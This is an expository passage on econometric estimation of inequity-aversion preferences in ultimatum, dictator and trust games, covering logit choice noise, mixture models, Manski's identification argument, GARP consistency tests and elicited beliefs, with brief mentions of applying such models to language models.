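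Rejections of overly generous offers can also provide information about β. The model implies that anyone who turns down the whole pie has a β above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt ruled out as implausible. Yet 43.3% of the Dutch responders whom Bellemare and colleagues studied rejected both the lowest and the highest offers and accepted only those in between. Inequity aversion may not be the only reason. Bellemare and colleagues cite video experiments in which participants worried about losing face, or thought a very high offer unlikely. Under the strategy method, responders lose little by rejecting an offer that will probably never come.

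Some combinations of answers fit no value of α. A responder who accepts 20 and rejects 30 would need an α that is both at most 0.33 and at least 0.75. Bellemare and colleagues found no systematic pattern in the answers of 3.9% of responders and excluded them, although including them gave very similar estimates. A single mistake can also distort the estimate even when the answers are consistent. If someone with an α of 0.5 accepts 10 points by mistake and sees no other offer, we would infer that their α is at most 0.125.

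### The logit likelihood

The logit rule allows for mistakes. If v = s − α(100 − 2s) is the utility of accepting, the responder accepts with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−v/λ)).

Suppose α = 0.5 and λ = 10. Accepting 20 points is worth 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10, so the responder accepts with probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.27. Accepting 30 is worth 30 − 0.5 × 40 = 10, which raises the probability to 0.73.

| Offer out of 100 | Utility of accepting | Probability of accepting |
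|---|---|---|
| 10 | −30 | 0.05 |
| 20 | −10 | 0.27 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 30 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.99 |

Mistakes that lose more utility are rarer. This responder would be better off rejecting offers of both 10 and 20, but accepts 20 about five times as often as 10 because accepting 20 loses less utility.

An analyst can also work backwards from acceptance rates to parameters. Suppose a researcher offers a language model 20 points in 100 fresh conversations and it accepts 27 times, and then offers it 30 points and it accepts 73 times. The log odds, meaning the logarithm of acceptances divided by rejections, equal v/λ, or

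[(1 + 2α)s − 100α] / λ.

The log odds of acceptance are about −1 at an offer of 20 and +1 at an offer of 30, so they cross zero at 25. An acceptance threshold of 25% corresponds to α = 0.5. The log odds rise by 0.2 per point, so (1 + 2α)/λ = 0.2 and λ = 10. The position of the acceptance curve gives α, and its steepness then gives λ. Experiments with humans seldom measure one person's acceptance rates, so researchers usually have to pool many people's answers.

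Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, use a model of this general type to separate randomness in language models' choices from the preferences behind them. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, warn that an analyst who assumes perfect maximisation may mistake errors in reasoning for preferences. They add parameters for habits the logit rule leaves out, such as repeating the previous action or occasionally choosing without regard to value. Occasional careless choices matter because large mistakes are extremely unlikely under the logit rule. The responder in the table would reject an equal split less than 1% of the time, so one careless rejection of 50 points could noticeably raise the estimate of λ.

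For dictators, the logit rule gives every possible gift some probability. If a dictator with β = 0.25 and λ = 10 can give 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 points, each extra 10 points given lowers utility by 5, so the probabilities of these gifts are 41%, 25%, 15%, 9%, 6% and 3%. Noise can produce intermediate gifts even in the linear model, but it cannot make any of them the most likely. To explain why a person repeatedly gives 20 or 30, the analyst still needs a curved utility function, such as the one with squared payoff gaps.

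### The scale of utility

The logit formula contains only the ratio v/λ, so multiplying every utility and λ by ten changes no probability. The analyst therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether someone has strong preferences and a lot of noise or weak preferences and little noise, and has to fix the scale first. The Fehr-Schmidt function does this by giving one unit of the player's own money a value of 1, so λ is measured in money.

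The units then matter. Bellemare and colleagues paid participants in points worth one euro cent each, so a λ of 100 points equals a λ of 1 euro. The parameters α and β have no units, so they stay the same when an analyst switches from dollars to cents, but a coefficient on a squared gap changes, for instance from −0.01 in dollars to −0.0001 in cents.

An analyst who measures offers as percentages of the pie, and uses the same λ for pies of different sizes, also assumes that noise grows in proportion to the stakes and that the acceptance rate for a given share stays the same. If λ instead stays at 10 points when the pie doubles to 200 points, the utility of any given share doubles. Our responder's acceptance rate then falls from 27% to 12% for a 20% share and rises from 73% to 88% for a 30% share.

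Many authors report precision, the inverse of the noise parameter, and some write it as λ. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) compares precisions of 0.2 and 2, or noise parameters of 5 and 0.5. If one option is worth 5 more than the other, a player chooses it 73% of the time at a precision of 0.2 and almost always at a precision of 2.

Goeree and colleagues also explain why economists prefer the logit rule to an older formula by the psychologist Duncan Luce, in which the probability of an option is its payoff divided by the sum of all payoffs. With payoffs of 20 and 10, Luce's formula gives the better option a probability of 67%. Adding 100 to both payoffs lowers this to 52%, even though the difference between them stays at 10. The formula also fails for negative values, such as the −10 that our responder gets from accepting 20 points. The logit rule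 avoids both problems because it depends only on differences in utility. Quantal response equilibrium, a theory of how players with noisy choices respond to one another, usually uses the logit rule.

### Maximum likelihood and Bayesian estimates

Suppose a responder rejects 10 and 20 and accepts 30, 40 and 50. The likelihood of a set of parameters is the probability they give to exactly these answers. With α = 0.5 and λ = 10, it is

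0.95 × 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.48.

With the same λ, the likelihood is 0.03 for α = 0 and 0.23 for α = 1. An analyst choosing among these three values of α would pick 0.5. Maximum likelihood estimation makes the same comparison across all permitted values of α and λ, usually for many responders at once. The estimate of a parameter is precise if the likelihood drops steeply on either side of the best value, but if the likelihood hardly changes, the data contain little information about that parameter.

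The analyst cannot estimate λ from this responder alone. The five answers are consistent, so the likelihood approaches 1 as λ shrinks towards zero for every α between 0.33 and 0.75, the same bounds that the answers imply without any choice rule. The analyst needs either some inconsistent answers or an assumption that several people share the same parameters.

A Bayesian analyst begins with a prior, a probability for each parameter value before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood. With equal prior probabilities for α = 0, 0.5 and 1, and λ fixed at 10, the five answers lead to probabilities of 4%, 65% and 31%. The resulting distribution also shows how uncertain the estimate is. Priors help when each person makes only a few choices, but they can also hide that the data contain no information about a parameter. If responders never see an offer above half, and the prior treats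 β as unrelated to the other parameters, the final distribution for β is the same as its prior.

### What the choices cannot settle

Responders' answers to offers below half provide no information about β, and their answers to higher offers provide little unless they reject some. At λ = 10, a responder accepts 60 points with probability 99.8% if β is zero and 99.2% if β is 0.6. Telling these two responders apart would take a very large number of answers.

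Estimating α requires rejections. If every responder accepts every offer, the likelihood keeps rising as α falls, and the estimate ends up at the lowest value the analyst allows. This is a practical problem in direct play, where low offers are rare. Of the 875 ultimatum offers Fehr and Schmidt summarised, 71% gave the responder between 40% and 50% of the pie, and only 3.8% gave less than 20%. Accepting 40% shows only that α is no higher than 2.

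A motive that the formula omits is harder to detect, because the other parameters can absorb it. Suppose a responder also cares about efficiency and gains e units of utility for each point of the total payoff. When the responder earns x and is behind by g, the total is 2x + g, so the utility is

x − αg + e(2x + g) = (1 + 2e)x − (α − e)g.

Dividing by 1 + 2e, so that one's own money again has a value of 1, gives an apparent envy parameter of

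(α − e) / (1 + 2e).

A responder with α = 0.5, e = 0.1 and λ = 10 therefore behaves exactly like one with α = 0.33, λ = 8.3 and no interest in efficiency. An analyst could not distinguish them even with unlimited data from two-player games. When the responder is ahead, the apparent guilt parameter is (β + e)/(1 + 2e). So a taste for efficiency can look like less envy and, if β is below 0.5, more guilt.

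Bellemare and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They estimate that a substantial group of people do not mind being behind, especially by a large amount. They suggest that these people may care about efficiency, but their design cannot separate this from inequity aversion. Using groups of different sizes could help separate the two. In a group of three where both of the others are ahead, the person in the example would appear to have an α of 0.23 instead of 0.33.

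For predicting choices in two-player games, it doesn't matter whether the analyst calls this motive efficiency or low envy. Anger is different because it depends on how an offer came about. An analyst who used an α inflated by anger to predict choices between payoffs that nobody had proposed would expect too much envy. Econometricians call such an estimate a pseudo-true value, meaning the value that fits best when the model is wrong. Here that value changes with the game.

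The estimates that Nunnari and Pozzi collected show such a difference. The average α is about 0.83 in games where both players' moves matter, and 0.24 when one person simply chooses between payoffs. Nunnari and Pozzi interpret this as evidence that α in games includes reciprocity. Most of the comparison is between studies with different participants, so other differences between the studies may contribute. The average β shows the opposite pattern, at 0.23 in games and 0.37 in individual choices, which omitted anger alone would not obviously explain. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that people may feel worse about being ahead when they alone determined the outcome.

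### Differences between people

If a model uses one α for everyone, differences between people can look like noise. Suppose half of responders have α = 0, the other half have α = 4, and all have λ = 10. Overall, 37% accept an offer of 10 points and 50% accept an offer of 40. A model with a single α can fit such a flat curve only with a very high λ, even though most of these people answer consistently. Researchers can detect this error by collecting several answers from each person, because people who accept one low offer will tend to accept others.

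One solution is to estimate the parameters separately for each person. More than half of the estimates in Nunnari and Pozzi's collection are averages or medians of such individual results. But when each person makes only a few choices, random errors make people look more different than they are.

Another approach is to use random coefficients, which treat each person's parameters as draws from a distribution. Bellemare and colleagues write the linear envy parameter as

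α₁ = exp(a + u),

where a depends on characteristics such as age and education, and u is a normally distributed term for everything else about the person. The exponential keeps α₁ positive. Nobody observes u, so for each responder the analyst calculates the likelihood of all eight answers at many possible values of u and takes a weighted average:

L = ∫ [P(answer 1 | u) × … × P(answer 8 | u)] f(u) du.

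Here f(u) is the density of u, so more likely values of u count more in the integral. The full model has a similar term for guilt, and with that term the integral has no simple solution. Bellemare and colleagues approximate it by averaging over random draws, a method called maximum simulated likelihood.

They found that older and less educated people disliked being ahead more than others did, and that people with higher incomes disliked it less. These characteristics had little effect on envy, except that retired people were more envious. People with a strong dislike of being behind also tended to have a strong dislike of being ahead. But Nunnari and Pozzi found almost no correlation between α and β (0.04) across 140 pairs of estimates. They mostly compared averages for whole samples, which need not show how the two traits are related across individuals.

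Finite mixture models assume instead that the population consists of a few types, each with its own parameters. A person's likelihood is then

L = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + p_K L_K,

where p_k is the share of type k and L_k is the likelihood of the person's answers if they belong to that type. The analyst estimates the shares together with the parameters. Afterwards, p_kL_k/L gives the probability that the person belongs to type k. The number of types has to come from the analyst, who usually fits models with different numbers and compares them.

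An example that Nunnari and Pozzi take from Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019) shows how an average can mislead. In one of that study's mixture models, 40.5% of people have an α of −0.159, 47.4% have −0.065 and 12.1% have 0.437. The first two types slightly like the other player being further ahead, while the third dislikes it. The average is −0.042. Someone with that value would accept any positive ultimatum offer, but the third type would refuse anything below 23% of the pie. A proposer who planned for the average responder would wrongly expect about one responder in eight to accept such low offers.

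### The Fehr-Schmidt calibration and later estimates

Fehr and Schmidt calibrated their parameters, meaning they chose a simple distribution that roughly matched the results of earlier ultimatum experiments. They did not estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood.

| α | Share of people | Smallest acceptable share | β | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 1/4 | 0.25 | 30% |
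| 1 | 30% | 1/3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 4 | 10% | 4/9 | | |

Fehr and Schmidt infer α from responders' rejections. Every experiment had some responders who refused offers close to an equal split, and Fehr and Schmidt conservatively put their share at 10%, with an α of 4. At least another 30% refused less than a third of the pie, which implies α = 1. In the resulting distribution, 30% of responders accept a fifth of the pie, 60% accept three tenths and 90% accept two fifths. Fehr and Schmidt infer β from proposers' offers, which requires an assumption about what proposers believed.

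The average α is 0.85 and the average β is 0.315. Nearly half of the average α comes from the 10% of people with a value of 4. That value is uncertain because anyone who refuses 40% and accepts 45% could have an α between 2 and 4.5. The calibration has no standard errors, and economists disagree about how well it predicts behaviour in other games. Bellemare and colleagues found that its average α matched their Dutch estimates when the gap between payoffs was small, but not when it was large. Its average β was close to their estimate for young, highly educated people, who most resemble the students in earlier experiments, while other groups disliked being ahead more.

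Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis covers 145 estimates of α and 144 of β, mostly from laboratory experiments with students. The average α is 0.467, with a 95% probability that the true average lies between 0.302 and 0.642. The average β is 0.331, with a range of 0.266 to 0.396. These ranges describe uncertainty about the averages, and individuals differ much more widely. A responder with the average α would refuse offers below about 24% of the pie. An earlier version, *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022), covered 85 estimates from 26 articles and found a similar average α of 0.426.

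The average α depends on how one combines the estimates. Their mean is 0.33 and their median is 0.12, because a few very high values pull up the mean. Some articles report many estimates, including one with 21 values of α, and a statistical model that accounts for which estimates come from the same study gives a higher average of 0.467. Nunnari and Pozzi had to approximate the standard errors of 78 of the 289 estimates, but leaving these out raises this average only to 0.51.

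Selective publication could also distort the averages. Imprecise studies tend to report higher values of α, as one would expect if researchers were less likely to publish low or negative ones. Correcting for this lowers the average α to 0.34 and raises the average β to 0.40, both still clearly above zero. Nunnari and Pozzi do not find the evidence of selective reporting compelling, because negative values of α are impossible in some experimental tasks and most of the significant results are strong.

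The results don't support all of Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions. No estimate of β exceeds 1, but 57 of the 145 estimates of α are zero or negative. Nunnari and Pozzi also can't confirm that people generally dislike being behind more than being ahead, because the difference between the average α and the average β is not statistically significant. Someone with a negative α wants the other player to have more even when that player is already ahead, so the low estimates of α don't show that the people in those studies are selfish. In *Social Preferences*, a survey of the field, Fehr and Charness (2025) conclude that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference rather than being purely self-interested.

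Almost none of the variation in α is due to sampling error. About 58% of the variation is between studies and 42% is between estimates within the same study, which can differ because they use different utility functions or estimation methods on the same data. Part of the variation is related to the type of task. Geography may matter too, since participants in Southern Europe disliked being ahead more than those in Northern Europe or the United States. Students and other participants did not differ significantly, but only four of the 42 studies used only representative samples.

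## Why offers do not separate preferences from beliefs

Unlike a responder or a dictator, a proposer has to guess how the other player will react. This guess is a first-order belief, meaning the probabilities a player assigns to what the other player will do. A generous proposer who expects the responder to accept anything can make the same offer as a selfish one who fears rejection.

### The proposer's problem

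Let the pie be 100 points, s the offer, and Q(s) the probability, in the proposer's mind, that the responder accepts it. A Fehr-Schmidt proposer who offers no more than half ends up ahead by 100 − 2s if the responder accepts, so acceptance is worth

v(s) = 100 − s − β(100 − 2s).

Since rejection is worth zero, the proposer chooses the offer with the highest Q(s)v(s). The envy parameter α does not affect this choice, because the proposer never earns less than the responder.

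Suppose two proposers each choose between offering 50 and 30. The selfish one has β = 0, is sure that the responder would accept 50, and thinks the responder would accept 30 with probability 0.6. The equal split is worth 50 to this proposer, and the low offer is worth 0.6 × 70 = 42. The fair-minded one has β = 0.6 and expects the responder to accept anything. The equal split is again worth 50, and the low offer is worth 70 − 0.6 × 40 = 46, so both proposers offer 50.

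Many other pairs of preferences and beliefs lead to the same choice. If the proposer is sure the responder would accept 50, the equal split is better whenever Q(30) is below 50/(70 − 40β).

| Guilt parameter β | The proposer offers 50 instead of 30 if Q(30) is |
|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.71 |
| 0.2 | below 0.81 |
| 0.4 | below 0.93 |
| 0.6 | anything |

A dictator game would distinguish the two proposers, since the selfish one would keep all 100 points and the fair-minded one would give away half. Asking them how likely the responder was to accept an offer of 30 points would also work. Bellemare and colleagues asked proposers such questions in their Dutch experiment.

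When the proposer can offer any amount, the best offer below half satisfies

Q′(s)/Q(s) = (1 − 2β)/v(s).

The left side is the proportion by which one more point raises the chance of acceptance, and the right side is the proportion by which it lowers the proposer's utility if the responder accepts. If a proposer offers 40 and β is zero, the proposer must think that one more point would raise the chance of acceptance by 1.7% of its current value. The figure is 0.9% if β is 0.25, and 0.4% if β is 0.4. The analyst can't tell which of these is right from the offer alone, because it gives one equation with two unknowns, β and the increase the proposer expects.

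Offers still rule out some preferences. A proposer with β above 0.5 prefers an equal split, and would offer 40 only if they thought a larger offer was less likely to be accepted. An offer of 40 therefore suggests that β is no higher than 0.5, whereas an equal split is compatible with any β.

Risk aversion can lead a proposer to make the same offer as a concern for fairness would. Suppose a selfish proposer's utility is the square root of their earnings, and they think the responder would accept 30 with a probability of 0.8. Offering 30 would earn them 56 points on average, more than the certain 50 from an equal split. But the expected utility of offering 30 is 0.8 × √70 = 6.7, compared with √50 = 7.1 for the equal split, so this proposer also offers 50.

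### Manski's argument

Experimental economists often took equal splits as evidence of a widespread preference for fairness. Manski (2002), in *Identification of decision rules in experiments on simple games*, challenged this inference, and Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, restated the argument with six types of proposer. Each type has one of two utility functions and one of three beliefs. Proposers maximise either their own money or the product of the two players' payoffs, which gives both players equal weight.

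| Belief about the chance of acceptance | Offer by a proposer who maximises own money | Offer by a proposer who maximises the product |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% at an offer of 0 to 100% at 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Equals s/(100 − s), reaching 100% at 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Equals s/100, reaching 100% only at 100 | 50 | 67 |

Under the belief in the middle row, a selfish proposer who offers s expects to earn s/(100 − s) × (100 − s) = s. These expected earnings rise with the offer until it reaches 50, where acceptance is certain, so the selfish proposer offers 50. A fair-minded proposer with the same belief also offers 50. Four of the six types split the pie equally.

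The offer of 67 identifies a fair-minded proposer only because the list of beliefs is so short. A selfish proposer would also offer 67 if they were certain that responders refuse anything less. An offer of 25 is more informative, because someone who maximises the product would make it only if they thought larger offers were less likely to be accepted.

### What remains without rational expectations

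Economists often avoid this problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that players' beliefs equal the actual frequencies of others' choices. The analyst can then use responders' acceptance rates in place of Q. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a textbook chapter, describes an ultimatum experiment in which 89% of farmers accepted an offer of 40% of the pie, and far fewer accepted lower offers. A proposer who knew this could expect 0.89 × 60% ≈ 53% of the pie from offering 40%, which is more than an equal split could bring. Offering 30% would be better only if more than 76% of responders accepted it. A farmer who knew the acceptance rates might therefore have offered 40% even with no concern for the responder.

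Manski considers it implausible in most settings that people know the true probabilities. Someone trying to learn them has the same difficulties as an economist, including limited data and the need for assumptions. A proposer who plays once has no observations. Castillo and Cross (2004), in *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments*, add that assuming this knowledge is especially awkward when researchers are studying how preferences vary among participants, because it assumes that participants already know what the researchers are trying to learn.

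Participants differ widely in how likely they think a responder is to reject an offer. Castillo and colleagues asked 83 people how likely a responder was to reject $10 when the proposer would keep $50. About a fifth said there was no chance and another fifth put the probability above 70%, so at least one of these groups was wrong.

Castillo and Cross show that an experimenter can still obtain informative bounds on the distribution of types without the assumption. Suppose, as an invented example with Manski's six types, that 20% of proposers offer 25, 70% offer 50 and 10% offer 67. The proposers who offer 25 must be selfish and those who offer 67 must be fair-minded, while the rest could be either. The selfish share therefore lies between 20% and 90%. If we also allow other beliefs in which a higher offer is never less likely to be accepted, the upper bound rises to 100% but the lower bound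 stays at 20%.

*Bounding Preference Parameters under Different Assumptions About Beliefs* (Bellemare, Bissonnette and Kröger, 2010) calculated bounds for a version of the trust game with 38 pairs of players. Each player had $6. The sender either kept their $6 or invested it, in which case the responder received double. The responder could then return any amount, even to a sender who had invested nothing. Of the 38 senders, 24 invested.

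The model gives a sender's probability of investing as

P(invest) = Φ(bG + k),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and G is the amount the sender expects to gain by investing. The parameter b is the utility of a dollar, and k is any additional utility from investing, for example because the sender is altruistic or values a larger total. Without knowing anything about beliefs, the analyst can say only that G lies between −$12 and $12. At one extreme, the sender expects the responder to return all $18 after an investment and nothing otherwise. At the other, the sender expects to lose the investment but to receive the responder's $6 if they keep their own.

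Since 63% of senders invested, and Φ(0.34) is about 0.63, k must lie between 0.34 − 12b and 0.34 + 12b. The upper bound falls to 0.34 + 6b if senders expect responders to return at least as much after an investment as without one. Dividing k by b converts it to dollars. The table uses b = 0.117, which the three researchers estimated from senders' reported beliefs.

| What the analyst assumes or knows about beliefs | Value of investing beyond one's own expected money |
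|---|---|
| Nothing | −$9 to $15 |
| Senders expect at least as much back if they invest | −$9 to $9 |
| Beliefs that each sender reported | about $5 |

With this value of b, an analyst without belief data could not tell whether senders liked or disliked investing for its own sake. Assuming rational expectations would leave a single k for each b but would not determine b, because everyone would have the same G and the analyst could not see how investment changes with the expected gain. In fact, senders who kept their money put the chance of getting nothing back from an investment at 48% on average, while those who invested put it at 25%. An analyst who gave all senders the same belief would have to attribute their different choices to preferences or noise.

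The estimate from reported beliefs was still close to the values that rational expectations allow, perhaps because senders' errors were spread around the true averages. Another laboratory study, *How Do Behavioral Assumptions Affect Structural Inference?*, found no evidence that assuming rational expectations distorted its estimates of how participants differed. But its participants solved a decision problem over time and did not have to predict another person's sense of fairness. In their experiment with 38 pairs, Bellemare and colleagues also measured attitudes to risk and found that they were not significantly related to investment, so risk aversion probably does not explain why some senders kept their money.

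### Responders' beliefs and reputations

If responders care about intentions, their answers also depend on their beliefs. In the earlier example of a $2 offer from a proposer who could have split $10 equally, the responder starts to reject at a value of the reciprocity parameter Y between 0.10 and 0.17, depending on their second-order belief. An analyst who does not know this belief can conclude only that Y is at least 0.10 if the responder rejects, and at most 0.17 if the responder accepts.

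Unknown beliefs also make it hard to choose between theories. Halevy and Peters point out that different theories of social preferences all fit the usual experimental results, given suitable preferences and beliefs. They propose adding a minimum offer to the game. In their model, where preferences are interdependent, the minimum can lead proposers to offer less and responders to accept more often. Theories based purely on outcomes or on intentions predict the opposite, or no change.

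Repeated play adds reputation as another motive. Suppose a responder who cares only about money receives an offer of 20 points out of 100 and will face the same proposer in five more rounds. By rejecting, the responder gives up 20 points now but gains 100 later if the rejection persuades the proposer to offer 40 instead of 20 in every remaining round. The responder should therefore reject if they think the chance of persuading the proposer is above 20%. An analyst who ignored the later rounds would conclude from a rejection that the responder's α was at least 0.33.

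Concern for reputation can also look like generosity. A selfish trustee may return money so that the investor keeps sending it. Experimenters can limit this motive by pairing participants with a new stranger each round and withholding records of earlier play, a design that the textbook chapter *Some Classic Games of Iterated Dominance* mentions. Participants then have no reputation to build, although habits from everyday life, where people meet again, may still influence them.

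### A consistency test that leaves beliefs open

Castillo, Cross and Freer ran a consistency test that does not require the analyst to know a proposer's beliefs. They assume that preferences are quasi-monotone, meaning that a player welcomes any increase in their own payoff, provided the other player loses nothing and gains no more than they do. A player who has $10 while the other has $20 would welcome a change to $15 and $22, but might not welcome a change to $15 and $30, because the other player gains more. Selfish players and Fehr-Schmidt players with β below 1 both have quasi-monotone preferences.

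The test also assumes that proposers know responders have quasi-monotone preferences. If every responder with such preferences would like one division at least as much as another, the proposer must consider the first at least as likely to be accepted. Finally, the test assumes that proposers prefer a higher chance of a division they like to a lower chance of the same division. They need not maximise expected utility, so the test remains valid if they are risk-averse.

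Under these assumptions, if a proposer would rather have a given division than nothing, they would prefer to offer one that gives both players $1 more. The responder gains as much as the proposer and so likes the new division at least as well, which means that the proposer can't think it less likely to be accepted. The proposer also likes the new division better.

Each division, combined with the proposer's belief about its chance of success, is a lottery, so we can rank the divisions by how much the proposer likes these lotteries. This ranking mixes preferences and beliefs, but it is consistent, and a division that gives both players more always ranks higher. Afriat proved in 1967 that choices from budgets can come from such a ranking only if they satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). Under GARP, if someone's choices show, directly or through a chain of comparisons,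 that they like x at least as much as y, they never choose y when they could have had x with money to spare.

Suppose that in one game a proposer has $36, and each dollar for the responder costs the proposer a dollar. The proposer keeps $30 and offers $6. In another game the same proposer has $48, but each dollar for the responder costs two dollars. Here the proposer keeps $20 and offers $14. In each game the proposer could have chosen the split from the other game, with $2 left over in the first and $6 in the second. The choices therefore imply opposite rankings of the two splits, which violates GARP. No belief of the permitted kind can explain why this proposer gave more when giving was more expensive.

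The experiment used nine budgets, in which a dollar for the responder cost the proposer between 20 cents and $5. Every participant chose an offer in each game and decided, as a responder, whether to accept each of 13 possible divisions. Afterwards, the experimenters drew one game at random for payment and assigned the roles.

As proposers, 69 of the 83 participants never violated GARP, and nine of the other 14 did so only by a negligible amount. The test was hard to pass by chance. In simulations, 90% of artificial proposers who picked offers at random failed, as did 81% of those who drew each offer from the ones participants had made in that game.

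Responders' consistency needs a separate test, because each of their choices is between one division and nothing, and such choices can never violate GARP. But a responder with quasi-monotone preferences must accept any division that gives them at least as much as the proposer. If they accept $8 when the proposer gets $40, they must also accept $12 when the proposer gets $42. Of the 83 participants, 54 made no inconsistent choice, and 90% made at most five in 117 decisions. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because 31 of the 54 accepted every offer and so could not have been inconsistent.

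In a later experiment with 40 students at another university, 34 passed as proposers and 18 as responders. These students made higher offers and rejected more of them, so consistency among proposers does not seem to depend on one group's idea of fairness.

### What passing the test leaves open

Two proposers can satisfy GARP with identical choices made for different reasons. A selfish proposer who believes that responders reject any division that gives them less than the proposer will choose equal payoffs in all nine games. So will a proposer with β = 0.9 who expects responders to accept anything. Observing their choices on nine budgets distinguishes them no better than observing one. The ranking inferred from these choices could help predict either proposer's offer on a tenth budget if their beliefs stay the same, but it could not predict what they would choose as dictators.

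Passing the GARP test doesn't confirm the assumptions because, as Castillo and colleagues note, other assumptions also imply GARP, such as that people simply prefer more money for everyone. In their first experiment, 21 participants passed as proposers but failed as responders, which suggests that they had consistent preferences of some other kind. Participants' reported beliefs support the assumptions more directly. For 67 of the 83 participants, these beliefs fitted the assumption that responders have quasi-monotone preferences. In the later experiment, which paid participants for accurate beliefs, 30 of 40 passed a similar check that allowed for errors of five percentage points.

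The assumption about responders may hold less well outside universities. Many responders in the Dutch sample refused even an offer of the whole pie, which violates quasi-monotonicity. A Dutch proposer with accurate beliefs would therefore not have believed that quasi-monotonicity holds, as the test requires proposers to believe.

The GARP test also requires that a proposer's belief about whether a division will be accepted doesn't depend on the other divisions available. But responders in the mini-ultimatum games rejected the same offer at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered. If proposers anticipate this, they may think the same division is more likely to be rejected on one budget than on another, and they could violate GARP even if their preferences are consistent.

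A stricter version of the responder test does provide evidence about a particular utility function, the linear Fehr-Schmidt model. The test adds the assumption of convex preferences, which implies that someone who accepts a division will also accept the same shares of a smaller pie. Linear Fehr-Schmidt preferences are convex, so a responder who had them and made no mistakes would pass. Only the 31 participants who accepted every offer passed, so nobody who rejected an offer behaved exactly as the linear model predicts. Some of the 52 who failed may have made a few slips, but 45 of them had at least six violations each. This evidence doesn't depend on beliefs, because the responders knew what each answer would pay.

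### Goals and errors in planning

All of these explanations assume that players pursue their goals sensibly, given what they believe. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They study inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a computer system to infer people's goals from their behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. An observer can see the actions but not the reward function or the planner.

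Any reward function fits any behaviour if there are no restrictions on the planner, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. The table applies this to a responder who rejects an offer of 20 points out of 100.

| What the responder wants | How the responder plans |
|---|---|
| Money, but also not to be far behind | Chooses the best option |
| Only money | Wrongly treats a single game as the first of many |
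| Nothing in particular | Rejects low offers out of habit |
| To lose money and be far behind | Always chooses the worst option |

The last row is absurd, but choices alone can't exclude it. Because the logit rule depends only on v/λ, reversing the signs of both v and λ changes no probability. A responder with α = 0.5 and λ = 10 therefore accepts 20 points as often as one with the opposite preferences and λ = −10. Analysts exclude the second case by requiring λ to be positive, which assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones.

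The simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not necessarily the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. They find that empty explanations are very simple by this measure. For example, saying that a person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it, takes little more than a description of the behaviour. Reversing both the goals and the planning gives an explanation about as simple as the original. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it also has to state how strong each of the person's biases is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point without proving it, and their results hold only for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly.

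This problem is harder to solve than Manski's. Measured beliefs can separate the selfish proposer from the fair-minded one if both act sensibly on what they believe, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer knows what a person would do in every possible situation. The observer also needs assumptions about which goals are plausible and what counts as reasonable planning. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and the observer can't get them from behaviour alone. People make such assumptions whenever they judge that somebody has made a mistake, and they often agree with one another.

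In a simple bargaining game, the necessary assumptions are fairly mild. Few people would doubt that a responder prefers $8 to $2 if the proposer gets the same amount either way. The assumption that every participant understands the game is less safe. If someone rejects 20 points because they misread the instructions, the estimate of α rises just as if they were envious. Castillo, Cross and Freer had participants solve practice exercises before playing, which makes such mistakes less likely. A researcher can check whether a language model calculates the payoffs correctly, but has less reason to assume that its errors resemble human ones.

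## Estimation with measured beliefs

The simplest way to learn what a proposer expects is to ask. The answers may not be reliable, because people can respond to the wording of a question or describe others in a way that makes their own choice look sensible. Researchers who use these answers therefore need to model them as well as the choices.

### The Dutch experiment

In March 2004, Bellemare and colleagues ran an ultimatum game and a dictator game on the CentERpanel, an internet panel of about 2,000 Dutch households. They invited 1,410 members, of whom 147 declined, and assigned games and roles at random. Their analysis covers 377 proposers and 335 responders in the ultimatum game, and 260 dictators. Each pair had 1,000 points to divide, worth 10 euros. The first player could give the other 0, 150, 300, 450, 550, 700, 850 or 1,000 points, so an equal split was not possible.

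After choosing an offer, each ultimatum proposer estimated how many out of 100 people would accept or reject each of the eight offers. Of these proposers, 195 estimated acceptances and the other 182 estimated rejections. Proposers earned nothing for accurate answers.

The wording made a large difference. Proposers asked to estimate acceptances gave lower chances of acceptance than those asked to estimate rejections, except for offers close to half, where the two groups nearly agreed. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that this happens because people weigh losses more heavily than gains. A proposer may think that a responder gains little by accepting 150 points but loses a lot by rejecting them.

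### A joint model of beliefs and choices

Because of this framing effect, the analyst can't simply put the reported probabilities into the proposer's expected utility. The wording can't have influenced the offers, since proposers saw the belief questions only afterwards. Bellemare and colleagues therefore distinguish the belief that guided the offer from the belief that the proposer reported. For offer j, these are

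true belief: Qⱼ = γⱼ + c + u

reported belief: Pⱼ = γⱼ + c + u + φⱼF + eⱼ,

with both limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here γⱼ is the general level of belief for that offer, c the effect of characteristics such as age, u the proposer's personal optimism and eⱼ a random reporting error. F is 1 if the question was about acceptances and −1 if it was about rejections, so φⱼ measures the effect of the wording.

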